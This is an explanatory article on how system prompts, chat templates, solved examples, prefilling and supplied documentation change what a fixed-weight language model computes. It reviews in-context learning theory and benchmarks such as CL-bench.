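# How system prompts and prompt prefixes change what a language model can do

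## Model, prompt and configuration

Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals* tested a coding agent on functions of the web framework Next.js that were too new to be in its training data. The agent passed 53% of the tasks, and all of them once a file in the project pointed it to the framework's documentation.

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its output depends on a very large set of numbers fixed during training and on the text that comes before that output. In most products, the developer or operator supplies part of that text, called the system prompt, which goes before the user's message. Documentation, written procedures, solved examples and a request to reason step by step can all go in the same place, and any of them can turn a failure into a success without retraining. So it is hard to say what a model can do without also saying what text it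 was given.

### Weights, tokens and prediction

The numbers are the model's weights, or parameters. GPT-3, the OpenAI model presented in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), has 175 billion of them. The weights change during training but not during ordinary use. An example in a conversation can therefore affect later replies only while it remains in the text that the model receives, as Aalto University's course page *In-context Learning* explains. When a chatbot seems to remember last week's conversation, the application around it has stored some information and put it back into the input.

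Before text reaches the model, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and replaces each with a number. In OpenAI's guide to the prompt format of its gpt-oss models, the string "2 + 2 = 4." becomes a row of eight numbers, with 17 for each "2" and 19 for the "4". The context window is the largest number of tokens that a model can take in at once. GPT-3's held 2,048 tokens, which is a few pages. The inputs in a benchmark by Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) run to 65,000 tokens.

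Given such a row, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next:

p(next token | everything before it)

Software draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the end of the row and runs the model again on the longer row. An answer y, made of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, therefore follows an input x with probability

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

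Adding a page of documentation d before x changes the relevant probability from p(y | x) to p(y | d, x). The weights are unchanged, so p is the same function with a different input. A correct answer that was very improbable without the page may become the most likely one with it.

Results also depend partly on chance because the software picks each token at random, weighted by probability. Developers can often adjust this with a setting called "temperature". Near zero, the software almost always picks the most probable token, and at higher values it picks less probable ones more often. A model may therefore pass a task on one run and fail it on the next with the same prompt.

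### A prompt is one sequence

A chat window shows messages in separate boxes, but the model receives a single row of tokens. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the manual for a widely used software library, treats this as the main thing to grasp about chat models: whether or not anyone has trained them for chat, they continue a sequence. A chat template is the rule that turns the boxes into the row. It inserts markers, which are special tokens that show where each message starts, where it ends and whose it is. A short prompt, written out in full with the markers described in words, might run like this:

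> *(start of system message)* Translate Finnish words into English. *(end of message)* *(start of user message)* yksi: one. kaksi: two. kahvi: *(end of message)* *(start of assistant message)* The English word is

The developer wrote the instruction at the start. The user's part contains two solved examples and one unsolved case. The developer also supplied the last four words, though they look like the model's own, a technique called prefilling. All of this text is the prefix. The model starts generating after "is", and its first token should be "coffee".

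Hugging Face warns that if the prompt omits the marker that opens the assistant's message, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying. Prefilled words steer the model toward a particular form of answer. A developer who wants structured data can prefill the start of a data record, and the model will tend to complete the record without any preamble. Solved examples earlier in the prompt have a similar effect. In Aalto's demonstration, a plain request for translations produced an arrow between the Finnish and English words one time and a hyphen another time. When the prompt included solved examples in an odd format full of hash signs, the model used that format.

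Models learn what markers mean through training. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B share a base model, but their developers trained them with different markers. According to Hugging Face, models like these perform drastically worse with the wrong markers. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models on one particular format and advises against using them without it.

Training also teaches chat models to give the system prompt special weight. For gpt-oss, OpenAI ranks the system message first when instructions conflict, followed by the developer's message, the user's message, the model's own earlier text and the output of tools. Next-token prediction does not require such a ranking. A sentence consists of the same word tokens whether it appears in the system prompt or the user's message, but the markers around it differ. The model has learned to respond to that difference, though how reliably it does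 so has to be measured.

In the gpt-oss format, the "system message" contains settings such as the date and the reasoning effort, but what most people call a system prompt goes in the "developer message".

### Base, chat and reasoning models

A base model has had only the first and largest stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. It continues whatever text it is given. It may follow a question with an answer or with more questions in the same style, since lists of questions also appear in its training text. GPT-3 was a base model, so its prompts had to look like documents in which the right answer was the natural next line.

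Developers make a chat model by training a base model further on conversations in a fixed template. They usually add reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts the model's weights towards replies that people rated highly. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) observes that RLHF particularly strengthens the ability to do a task from a description alone. A chat model can therefore often do a task without examples when its base model needed several, and the results of comparing prompts on one of these models may not hold for the other.

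A reasoning model has been further trained to write a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before it answers. The gpt-oss models write these steps in a channel marked "analysis" and their answer in one marked "final". A line in the system message, such as "Reasoning: high", sets how much reasoning they write, and the default is medium. A reasoning model therefore writes part of the prefix that precedes its final answer, even when the developer's prompt doesn't ask for reasoning.

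### What "bare" leaves out

A bare model can mean one without a system prompt, without solved examples, without written reasoning or without tools. Each of these can be present or absent independently, giving sixteen combinations, so there is no single baseline for measuring what documentation or examples add. The Vercel agent that scored 53% was bare in that it had no documentation. It could still explore and write to the project's files through a harness, the software that feeds a model its input, runs its tool calls and returns the results.

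A model may receive a hidden system prompt even when the user supplies none. In August 2025 Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, sent GPT-5 "current date" through OpenAI's API without a system prompt and got the correct date back. The weights cannot contain today's date, so the model had probably received hidden text that included it. When he added a system prompt telling the model to speak French, it gave the date in French, so his prompt had been added to the hidden text rather than replacing it. Another user extracted what looked like the hidden prompt, including a default setting for how wordy the answers should be. Willison thought the extract was accurate but could not confirm it.

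Some baselines are no longer available. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide* for Claude Fable 5.1, the model determines when and how much to reason, and a request that switches reasoning off returns an error. So does a request with a prefilled answer, which had been the other way to make a model answer immediately. Outside testers therefore cannot use that interface to measure how Fable 5.1 performs without reasoning. In 2025, Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response* still recommended prefilling, though only with extended reasoning off. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 also reject any sampling temperature except the default, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform*.

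Tools add a complication because the model learns about them through text. In the gpt-oss format, the developer message lists each function the developer adds, with its name, arguments and comments on what it does. The function's results come back as further messages. Removing a tool therefore limits what the model can do and also removes text from the prompt that may have contained useful hints about the task.

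A configuration is everything besides the weights that affects a result, including the system prompt, examples, reasoning setting, sampling, tools and harness. A baseline is one configuration among others, best described by which of these parts the tester left out.

### Zero, one and few shots

The habit of comparing configurations began with GPT-3. In 2020 the usual way to get a language model to do a task was fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights by training it further on thousands or more labelled examples. Brown and colleagues left the weights unchanged and put the task in the prompt, which they called in-context learning. They defined three settings. Zero-shot prompts gave an instruction in plain language and no solved examples. One-shot prompts added one solved example. Few-shot prompts included as many solved examples as the context window would hold, typically 10 to 100.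 For most tasks, the researchers drew these examples at random from the task's training set.

A zero-shot prompt contains no examples of the task, but it still has to be worded in some way. Brown and colleagues thought this setting was sometimes unfairly hard, because even a person may need to see an example to know what form the answer should take.

GPT-3 answered factual questions from two datasets without consulting any documents. On WebQuestions, its accuracy rose from 14.4% zero-shot to 25.3% one-shot and 41.5% few-shot. On TriviaQA, it rose only from 64.3% to 68.0% and 71.2%. The examples were chosen at random, so they were unlikely to contain the facts needed for the next question. The GPT-3 paper tentatively attributes the larger gain on WebQuestions to the examples helping the model adapt to questions, or a style of answer, unlike those it had met in training.

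Adding text to the prompt did not always help. LAMBADA asks for the last word of a passage, but a prompt with no examples doesn't show that the answer should be exactly one word. GPT-3 scored 76.2% zero-shot, fell to 72.5% with one example in a fill-in-the-blank format, and rose to 86.4% with several. The smallest model in the study lost almost 20% in the same few-shot format. The researchers guessed that the models needed several examples to recognise the pattern.

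These figures are six years old and describe a base model that nobody would now choose for such work. The terms are still used, though their meanings have shifted somewhat. Brown and colleagues left open whether a model in these settings learns a new task or recognises one from its training, and they chose their terms to cover both. Dou and colleagues use "in-context learning" only for picking up a simple pattern from instructions and a few examples, and "context learning" for acquiring new knowledge from long material. The broader sense is more useful for comparing kinds of prompt. In that sense, in-context learning is any change that input text causes in a model's behaviour on a task while its weights stay the same.

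### Scores with the configuration attached

A compact notation keeps the parts of a result apart. Write

S(M, c, T)

for the score of model M, meaning one particular set of weights, under configuration c on the task set T. The score is usually a pass rate, the share of tasks solved. The GPT-3 results on WebQuestions then read

S(GPT-3, zero-shot, WebQuestions) = 14.4%

S(GPT-3, few-shot, WebQuestions) = 41.5%

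M and T are the same in both lines, so the difference of 27.1 percentage points comes from the change in c. The phrase "GPT-3's score on WebQuestions" is therefore ambiguous unless c is also specified.

Because sampling is random, S is an average over many runs, and any published figure is an estimate of it. The rule for counting a success also has to be specified. For example, Next.js's agent evaluations page counts a task as solved if any of four attempts passes, which gives a higher figure than a single attempt would when a model succeeds only some of the time.

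Elicitation is the effort to find a configuration in which the model does as well as it can. Brown and colleagues did a little of it: where a task had separate development data, they tried several numbers of examples there and used the best number for the final test. If C is the set of configurations that the rules of a test permit, and c₀ is the one the tester used, the elicitation gap is

max over c in C of S(M, c, T) − S(M, c₀, T)

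The second term is a measurement, but nobody can compute the first because C contains every prompt that anyone might write. Searching some of those prompts can put a lower bound on the gap, but it cannot show that the gap is zero.

The same system prompt and examples become different token sequences when sent to Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, because each model has its own prompt template. Using identical markers for both would handicap at least one of them, so a tester who wants to compare them under the same configuration has to choose between holding the text constant and giving each model the prompt format that suits it.

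## How a prompt changes what fixed weights compute

A prompt leaves the model's weights fixed, so it can only affect the computation that turns input tokens into next-token probabilities. Some researchers treat that computation as statistical inference about which task the text belongs to. Others look for the parts of the network that carry out a task, or express the prompt's effect as an equivalent change to the weights. These descriptions can all be true at once, much as a programmer can describe a chess program by its strategy or by its code. The evidence for them is uneven. Some comes from working language models, some from tiny networks that predict coin flips, and some from models with hand-chosen weights.

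### Where a prompt enters the computation

Almost all current language models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and pass the vectors through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer and a small feed-forward network called an MLP. The attention layer has several heads working in parallel, which bring information to each position from itself and the positions before it. For each position, a head scores all of these positions, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and returns a weighted average of what the positions hold. The MLP then transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last block, the vector at the final position determines the probabilities for the next token.

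Training fixes the matrices that produce attention scores, but the share of attention each position receives also depends on the text, so the same weights can route information differently for different prompts. Attention is also the only part of a transformer block that moves information between positions. A solved example can therefore affect a later answer only if some attention head attends to it, directly or through positions in between.

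### Inferring the task

A document usually keeps to one subject and form, so a model that predicts biographies well has to infer from the first few sentences that the text is a biography. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) proposed that few-shot prompts work through the same ability. Given the prompt "Albert Einstein was German. Mahatma Gandhi was Indian. Marie Curie was", a model that has inferred the pattern of names and nationalities puts most of its probability on "Polish".

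Write c for the text in front of a question x, and k for a task that the text might belong to. Then

p(y | c, x) = Σₖ p(y | k, c, x) · p(k | c, x)

The model's prediction is an average over tasks. For each task, the average takes the probability of the answer y if that task is the right one and weights it by the probability of the task given the prompt.

Suppose there are only two candidate tasks. Translating Finnish words into English has a prior probability of 0.01, and continuing a list of Finnish words has a prior probability of 0.99. Each solved translation in the prompt is ten times more likely if the task is translation. By Bayes' rule, each example multiplies the odds of translation by ten, from 1:99 to 10:99, 100:99 and then 1000:99. After three examples, the probability of translation is 1000/1099, or about 0.91. Suppose also that the model gives the right English word 90% of the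 time if the task is translation and 5% of the time otherwise.

| Solved examples | Probability of the translation task | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 6% |
| 1 | 0.09 | 13% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 48% |
| 3 | 0.91 | 82% |
| 4 | 0.99 | 89% |

The model's ability to translate is the same in every row. The examples would raise the measured pass rate from 6% to 82% only by moving probability from word lists to translation. A single instruction could have the same effect if it were a thousand times more likely to precede translations than word lists.

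In this calculation, adding examples cannot raise the pass rate above 90%. It also cannot make a task with a prior of zero more likely, because multiplying zero by ten still gives zero. Text can also help through the first factor, which depends on c too. For example, a page of documentation may supply a fact that the answer needs, even when the task is already clear.

Xie and colleagues proved a version of this for an artificial setting in which each training document comes from a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between hidden states and emits a token from each. The document's "concept" sets the probabilities of those moves. A few-shot prompt differs from these documents because it joins separate examples. In a biography, "German" might be followed by an occupation, but in the prompt it is followed by "Mahatma Gandhi". These unnatural joins make the concept harder to infer.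 They proved that the most probable answer still converges on the right one as examples accumulate, provided that each example distinguishes the true concept from the others by more than the joins can obscure. Longer examples also help, because the information in an example grows with its number of tokens while the error from the joins stays bounded.

The proof assumes that the model has learned the training distribution exactly and that the concept behind the prompt belongs to that distribution. It therefore describes how a model selects a task it already learned in training. Later work, surveyed in *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), relaxed some of the assumptions.

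To test the theory, Xie and colleagues generated a small synthetic dataset in this way and trained transformers on it, along with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a sequence one token at a time. Both kinds learned in context, and their accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. The concept structure in the training data was crucial. Larger models did better in context even when they predicted the training data no better than smaller ones, so something besides the training distribution matters that the theory does not cover.

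Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, give the standard argument for why next-token training would produce something like Bayes' rule. Training repeatedly draws a task at random, generates a sequence from it, and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the prediction error. The predictor with the lowest average error is the Bayesian one, which weighs each task by how well it fits the sequence so far. A network that trains long enough, and is large enough to represent that predictor, should come close to it.

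Genewein and colleagues use coin flips as a test case. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, the Bayesian predictor is Laplace's rule: after h heads in n flips, the chance of another head is (h + 1)/(n + 2). After two heads in eight flips, that is 3/10. The trained weights encode this rule, which computes the estimate from the flips in the context. They caution that large language models may fall short of this ideal because their data and capacity are limited. Experiments on real models that give examples false labels, or vary the number of examples, provide evidence on how far this Bayesian account applies.

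### Copying circuits and task vectors

Bayes' rule describes which predictions come out of the network, without identifying the parts that produce them. One part that researchers understand well is the induction head, which continues a sequence that has occurred before. Take a text that contains the invented name "Zorvik Malen" and, a page later, "Zorvik" again, and treat each word as one token. The completion then takes three steps:

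1. In an early layer, a head at the position of "Malen" attends one place back and adds a record that the preceding token was "Zorvik".
2. In a later layer, the induction head at the second "Zorvik" looks for positions with a record of that very token. "Malen" gets the highest score.
3. The head copies "Malen" to the current position, which raises its probability as the next token.

A model can repeat a name from the prompt even if the name never occurs in its training data, because its weights contain a procedure for matching and copying text. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) found that induction heads, the attention heads that carry out this procedure, form during a short period early in training. In the same period, models abruptly become better at predicting tokens late in a text relative to tokens near its start. In small models made only of attention layers,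 removing the heads removed most of that advantage. For large models, the evidence was mainly that the two changes happened at the same time.

Exact copying can't explain how a model translates a word whose translation isn't in the prompt. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, looked for a more abstract representation of the examples. They ran a model on a few-shot prompt and saved the vector at the last position in one of the middle layers. They then gave the model a new input with no examples and put the saved vector in the corresponding place. The model usually performed the task the examples had demonstrated. The vector came from a run with a different query, so it could not simply have contained the answer to the new one.

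Todd and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced a similar effect to a small set of attention heads. They averaged each head's output over many prompts for one task, then added the averages into a single vector. That vector could trigger the task in a zero-shot prompt, and even in running text that looked nothing like the original examples.

A task vector is a compact internal record of which task the prompt belongs to, which is what one would expect to find if the model were inferring a task. These experiments also intervene on trained language models, so they show that the vector affects the answer. But a vector that makes the model turn "hot" into "cold" relies on weights that already link the two words. It is less clear that one vector could replace a long manual containing dozens of separate facts, since attention heads can retrieve each fact from the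 manual's text.

The relative importance of the two kinds of head seems to change with model size. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, switched off one kind at a time in a dozen language models. Few-shot accuracy depended mostly on the heads that produce function vectors, especially in the larger models. Many of those heads had been induction heads earlier in training, so the copying circuit may be a precursor to the more abstract one.

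Training also affects how much a model uses its context. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) compared versions of Qwen3-1.7B in four subject areas. In all four, the versions fine-tuned with relevant documents in their context later gave more of their attention to the context than other versions did. The same documentation may therefore help one model more than another for reasons unrelated to their knowledge of the subject.

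### The prompt as a temporary change of weights

Task vectors change what passes through the network. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, show that one can describe the effect of a prompt as a change to the weights instead. Let a(x) be the vector that attention hands to the MLP at the position of a query x when there is no context, and a(c, x) the vector when the context c is present. The MLP begins by multiplying this vector by a matrix W. Define

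ΔW = W (a(c, x) − a(x)) a(x)ᵀ / |a(x)|²

where a(x)ᵀ is the same vector written as a row and |a(x)|² is its squared length, which must not be zero. Then, since a(x)ᵀa(x) = |a(x)|²,

(W + ΔW) a(x) = W a(x) + W (a(c, x) − a(x)) = W a(c, x)

The MLP with altered weights and no context produces the same output as the original MLP with the context. ΔW is the smallest change to W that achieves this match. Most transformers also add each block's input back to its output, and for those Dherin and colleagues must correct a vector as well as the matrix.

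An example with two-number vectors shows how narrow the change is. Let W be the identity matrix, which leaves vectors as they are, and let a(x) = (1, 0) and a(c, x) = (1, 2). Adding ΔW to W then adds twice the first number to the second, so W + ΔW turns (1, 0) into (1, 2), the same result W gives for a(c, x). For another query with a(x′) = (0, 1), W + ΔW returns (0, 1), as W would. If the context would also have changed the answer to x′, this ΔW does not reproduce that change.

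The identity holds for any context, including gibberish, and for any weights, including random ones before training, so it doesn't show that a model retrains itself whenever it reads a prompt. Calculating ΔW requires first running the model with the context to get a(c, x), and the next query needs a new ΔW. Learning normally means that something acquired from the examples carries over to other cases, which the algebra doesn't guarantee.

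Dherin and colleagues also track ΔW as the context tokens arrive one by one, and write the sequence of changes as gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts weights in training. They acknowledge that any series of additive changes can be written this way. The comparison is more informative for a simplified transformer with hand-picked weights and no softmax (the step that converts attention scores into shares). In that model, reading a set of input-output pairs amounts to exactly one step of gradient descent on the squared prediction error. This shows that a transformer can contain a learning procedure, but not whether training puts one into a large language model.

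Their experiments use small transformers trained on linear regression, where each prompt contains pairs from a new linear function and the model predicts the next value. In a ten-layer model, the outputs with the context and with altered weights agreed to about one part in a million, which confirms the algebra. Two other results are more informative about learning. When they fine-tuned the MLP weights on the examples in the prompt, the test error fell much as it did with the implicit changes, and the two sets of changes pointed in similar directions. They also fitted a single weight change to as many as 100 queries under one context and tested it on 100 new queries. As they included more queries in the fit, predictions on the new ones came closer to those of the model with the full context. A change that works for queries outside the fit must capture something general about the function,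 but so far the evidence comes from regression problems.

### What a prefix leaves unchanged

A prompt acts like a change of weights that depends on the query, but it can't do everything fine-tuning can. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, found that the arithmetic of attention restricts it. They analyzed prefix-tuning, which places learned vectors in front of the content at every layer. Such a prefix can imitate any text prompt and also do things that text can't, so a limit on it applies to text as well.

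Suppose a head at some position gives shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three content tokens. Adding one prefix vector adds one more competitor for attention. If it takes half, the content tokens keep 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, still in the ratio 6:3:1. In general, if the prefix takes a share α,

new share of a content token = (1 − α) · old share

new output = α · v + (1 − α) · old output

where v is a vector that depends on the prefix and not on the content. Petrov and colleagues conclude that a prefix can't change what a head attends to within the content. It can only draw attention away and push the output in a direction of its own. Fine-tuning changes the matrices behind the scores and can rearrange the shares at will.

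In one experiment, a small transformer was trained to sort numbers in ascending order, and its single attention head learned to attend to the smallest numbers first. Fine-tuning taught the model to sort in descending order, which requires attending to the largest numbers first, but prefix-tuning did not. With the tuned prefix in place, the head still attended to the zeros, the smallest numbers, and the output wasn't sorted at all.

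A prefix can do more than this result may suggest. The equations take the content vectors entering a layer as given, which holds in the first layer, where Petrov and colleagues confirmed the prediction on LLaMA, a trained language model. In deeper layers, the prefix has already changed the content vectors, so the scores between them can change too. And when a prefix has many positions, v is a mixture whose proportions depend on the token doing the attending. For a question about one function, the model can draw on the paragraph of the manual that describes it, and for the next question, on a different paragraph. Petrov and colleagues found little of this variation in tuned prefixes, where attention was spread in nearly the same way for every input. But induction heads attend to different places for different tokens, so this finding may not carry over to a page of text.

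Petrov (2023) writes in the abstract of a workshop version with the same title that such methods "cannot learn tasks requiring new attention patterns". The 2024 conference version changes this to "may not be able to". The softer wording fits the evidence better, because a deep model may be able to produce the same output in several ways.

Genewein and colleagues used a Bayesian analysis to find a different limit on prompting. They trained transformers and LSTMs on sequences of 100 flips, each from a coin with a random bias, then looked for a prefix that would prepare the network to predict a coin with a 20% chance of heads. In theory, a long enough run of flips does this by bringing the network's estimate close to 20%. Six flips are too few, even with the best of the 64 possible sequences, because under Laplace's rule one head in six gives an estimate of 25% and no heads gives 12.5%. A soft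 prompt of the same length did reach optimal performance. Soft prompts consist of freely chosen vectors that need not match any token, so they can put the network into states that no text of that length would produce.

The second target was a mixture in which each sequence came from one of two equally likely coins, one with a 20% chance of heads and the other with an 80% chance. No prefix produced optimal predictions, not even a soft prompt of 25 vectors, but training the weights did. Flips in a prefix narrow the predictor's estimate to a single value, so they can't leave it split between the two coins. A run with few heads moves the estimate toward 20%, one with many heads moves it toward 80%, and a balanced run moves it toward 50%, which matches neither coin.

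Both coins lay well within the pretraining range, so an unfamiliar task did not cause this failure. Genewein and colleagues argue separately that a prompt may fail when a task demands behaviour unlike any in pretraining. They support this with theory and a citation of Petrov and colleagues, but have no coin experiment for it. They add that it is hard to say what behaviour would be new for a large language model, since nobody knows the pretraining distribution explicitly and these models can already carry out sophisticated algorithms. A task can be absent from the training text and still combine things the model does well.

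### What prompts can do in specially built models

Several theorems show that prompts can make a frozen transformer compute almost any function, but most of them prove only that some weights exist for which this is true. Knowing what GPT-3 or a current model can do would require a result about the weights that training produced.

Petrov and colleagues prove one such theorem themselves. If the vocabulary has V tokens, and the prefix, question and answer are each one token long, there are Vⱽ ways to assign answers to questions but only V prefixes. With three tokens, that is 27 assignments and three prefixes. In a transformer built for the purpose, a single soft vector can select any of the 27, because the vector holds a table of answers and the weights look up the right entry. There is no particular reason to expect a trained model to contain that lookup procedure.

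Larger constructions follow the same plan. *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures* (2025) reviews a proof that learned prefixes can steer a frozen transformer to approximate any continuous function on sequences, with only one attention head but a depth that grows with the length of the sequence. *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) constructs an eight-layer transformer for approximating continuous functions, and replaces a standard component of its first layer with a special one to keep the prompts short. Qiu and colleagues (2025) proved that prompting is Turing complete, meaning that for any computable function there is a prompt that makes their transformer compute it. They, too, chose the weights to make this possible. (Theorems about written reasoning steps concern the model's own output and raise other questions.)

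Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, point out that nothing guarantees that training finds the weights these proofs require. They instead use an untrained transformer with one attention layer and random weights. They show that for any function that doesn't vary too abruptly, there is almost surely a soft prompt that makes this transformer approximate it. Each prompt vector stores an input and the function's value there. Attention gives the largest shares to the stored inputs nearest the query, and the output is the average of the stored values, weighted by those shares. The limit that Petrov and colleagues found doesn't matter here, because the query is a single vector and there is no attention among content tokens to rearrange.

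In this construction the prompt holds the whole task and the weights hold no skill, so it is the opposite extreme from inferring a task learned in training. It also needs a long prompt. For reasonably smooth functions of d variables, the error bound shrinks roughly as n^(−2/(2 + d)) with n stored points. Halving the bound takes four times as many points when d is 2, and 64 times as many when d is 10.

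Genewein and colleagues found in experiments that a soft prompt made an untrained transformer predict coin flips almost optimally, though its performance dropped quickly beyond the 50 flips used for tuning. The same method barely helped an untrained LSTM. All of this depends on choosing vectors freely, which someone typing a system prompt can't do.

Prompts written in ordinary text are more limited. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that, for some sets of questions, no transformer can be steered by text prompts to every possible set of answers if the prompt may grow only polynomially with the answers. If the length of the answers has a fixed cap, such a transformer does exist, but its designer has to know the questions in advance.

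They also show that finding the best prompt is hard. Deciding whether any prompt of reasonable length brings a given transformer's error below a given level is NP-complete, even for a task with one question and one answer, so a fast method that works for every transformer and task is very unlikely to exist. Trying every prompt up to a given length would always find the best one, but the number of prompts grows exponentially with the length. The proof encodes logic puzzles in a transformer's weights, so it describes the worst case, and trained models may well be easier to search.

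Yu and colleagues also prove two theorems about length, which apply to any transformer of the standard type they define. Under the first, if the answer is much longer than the prompt, the prompt hardly changes the average error per token. The prompt can still matter, because making the first word of a 10,000-token answer a thousand times more probable changes the average by less than 0.001, yet that word may decide how the rest goes. Under the second, if the prompt is much longer than the answer, two questions of the same length with the same last token receive nearly the same answer. The length at which this happens depends on the transformer and could be far beyond the context window of a given trained model, so the theorem is no reason to expect that a 65,000-token manual will make the model ignore a question.

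Yu and colleagues also study when a prompt that works on a sample of questions will work on others of the same kind. Their guarantee requires a sample that grows in proportion to the length of the prompt. For a prompt of 100 tokens, a vocabulary of 50,000 and a margin of ten percentage points, their formula gives a sample size of roughly 890,000 questions at 95% confidence. The number is so large because the guarantee covers every prompt of that length, including any that a search might have fitted to the sample. A single prompt written before anyone looks at the test questions needs only a few hundred questions for the same margin.

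## Documentation that supplies missing facts

Some tasks require a fact that the model did not learn in training, and a prompt can supply it. Suppose a company puts the code R7 on every refund above 400 euros. A model that was not trained on this rule cannot infer the code, because nothing in its training implies it. If the prompt states the rule, the model only has to recognise that a refund is above 400 euros and copy the code.

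The gain from a document d is the difference

S(M, c + d, T) − S(M, c, T)

where c + d is the configuration c with the document added. The second score is the context-free control, a run of the same tasks without the document. If it is no higher than guessing would produce, the weights and the question together did not contain what the task needs. The control is less useful when a task has few possible answers. Asked whether an invented law permits a sale, a model will be right about half the time without reading the law.

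Only part of most documentation is new to the model. A manual repeats much of what a model learned in training, and a coding agent can often find the rest in the project's own files. Measured gains from documentation therefore range from zero to 47 percentage points.

### Tasks built on new knowledge

CL-bench, a benchmark that Dou and colleagues at Tencent and Fudan University published in February 2026, is close to a pure test of whether a model can use facts it gets only from the prompt. Specialists wrote 500 contexts and 1,899 tasks, spending about 20 hours on each context and its tasks. They invented some of the knowledge, such as a fictional country's legal system with its own precedents, or a programming language with its own syntax. For other contexts they altered real material, or used sources too new or too obscure to be well covered in training data. Altered scientific definitions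 are particularly awkward, because the model learned the usual version in training and has to follow the prompt instead. Each context contains everything its tasks require, so the model doesn't have to search for anything. The input averages 10,400 tokens.

Tasks have an average of 16.6 yes-or-no criteria, called rubrics, which check things like facts, calculations and format. A response succeeds only if it satisfies every criterion for its task. GPT-5.1 grades the responses, and its verdicts agreed with those of two other models more than 90% of the time.

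As a control, Dou and colleagues removed the contexts from 1,000 randomly chosen tasks. GPT-5.1, the best of the ten models they tested, solved 0.9% of these. With the contexts, it solved 23.7% of the full set, and the ten models averaged 17.2%. Nearly all of GPT-5.1's successes therefore depended on the supplied text. Some of that dependence may have little to do with subject matter, since a response can fail the whole task by missing a format requirement that appears only in the context.

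| Category | What the contexts contain | Mean input (tokens) | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain knowledge reasoning | Fictional law, new financial instruments | 8,300 | 25.3% |
| Rule system application | New games, formal systems, programming languages | 12,200 | 23.7% |
| Procedural task execution | Product manuals, workflows | 8,500 | 23.8% |
| Empirical discovery and simulation | Experimental data, simulated environments | 16,700 | 18.1% |

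The strict scoring can fail a response whose main answer is right. One task gave GPT-5.2 data on an electron spiralling through a magnetic field and asked for its angle of entry. The model calculated the correct angle but failed because it did not explain the field direction it had assumed or state the units of the positions. There is also no human baseline, so we don't know what a careful human reader with the same documents would score.

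The ten models all date from 2025, and their developers have released several generations since, so the 23.7% is best read as a result from late 2025. The gap between the two conditions is more durable evidence than that figure, because both results come from the same model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, follows CL-bench through its public leaderboard.

### Text that models overlook or misapply

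Putting the necessary facts in the prompt raised GPT-5.1's success rate from almost zero to about a quarter of the tasks, but it still failed the other three quarters. Dou and colleagues sorted the failures by type, and a single response could show several types. Depending on the model, between 55% and 66% of failed responses ignored something in the context, and between 60% and 66% used it wrongly. A third or more of failed responses had format errors. The stronger models tended to ignore less of the context, but they misapplied it about as often as the weaker ones.

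Gemini 3 Pro made both kinds of error on a task about a fictional drone company. The context is the documentation for the company's control software. A user asks for an urgent delivery of hazardous goods and demands a function that would skip the safety checks. No such function exists. Gemini correctly refused to use it and offered a safe alternative, but left out the mandatory request for airspace clearance, which the documentation describes. It also did not fill in the drone's number or the destination, though the user had given both. The response met two of the four rubrics.

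Models scored lower on tasks with longer contexts. Most solved roughly 25% to 35% of the tasks with contexts under 4,000 tokens, and 5% to 10% of those with contexts above 32,000. GPT-5.1 scored highest in the longest group, at 16.2%. Length may not be the only cause, because the tasks with long contexts also differ in kind. Tasks in the empirical category have the longest inputs on average, and they require the model to work out a rule from data, while the other categories state the rule. To isolate the effect of length, a tester would have to pad the short contexts with irrelevant text and ask the same questions again.

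More reasoning helped somewhat, though a few models gained nothing. Raising GPT-5.1's reasoning effort from low to high increased its score from 21.2% to 23.7%, and Kimi K2's reasoning version scored 5.7 points higher than its non-reasoning version. The benefit was often minimal for short contexts and grew as contexts got longer.

A model can have a rule in its context and still be unable to use it, as results within the rule-system category show. When the context held regulations, every model solved more than 29% of the tasks, and GPT-5.1 solved more than 40%. With new mathematical systems, most models stayed below 15%. Both kinds of context state their rules in full, but applying a regulation largely means finding the right provision, whereas a proof requires a chain of steps that the context does not contain. Dou and colleagues note in their discussion that although the knowledge is new,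 the model has to supply the reasoning itself.

Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) built this distinction into *CLBench-V*, a benchmark whose contexts mix text with images, tables and maps. Some tasks only require the model to locate evidence. Others supply new values for a familiar method, and a third group requires the model to learn a new rule or conclusion. Calculating a company's return on equity from its financial report belongs to the middle group:

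return on equity = net profit margin × asset turnover × equity multiplier

A model can get this formula from its weights, but it has to take the numbers from the report. A margin of 10%, a turnover of 0.8 and a multiplier of 2 give 16%, and an error in any of the three makes the answer wrong. Across 3,443 items and six models, the best overall score was 0.2847 out of 1. InternVL3.5-30B-A3B scored highest on locating evidence and learning new knowledge, and Qwen3.5-Plus scored highest on applying new values. The overall score combines several kinds of grading, so it is not comparable with a CL-bench pass rate.

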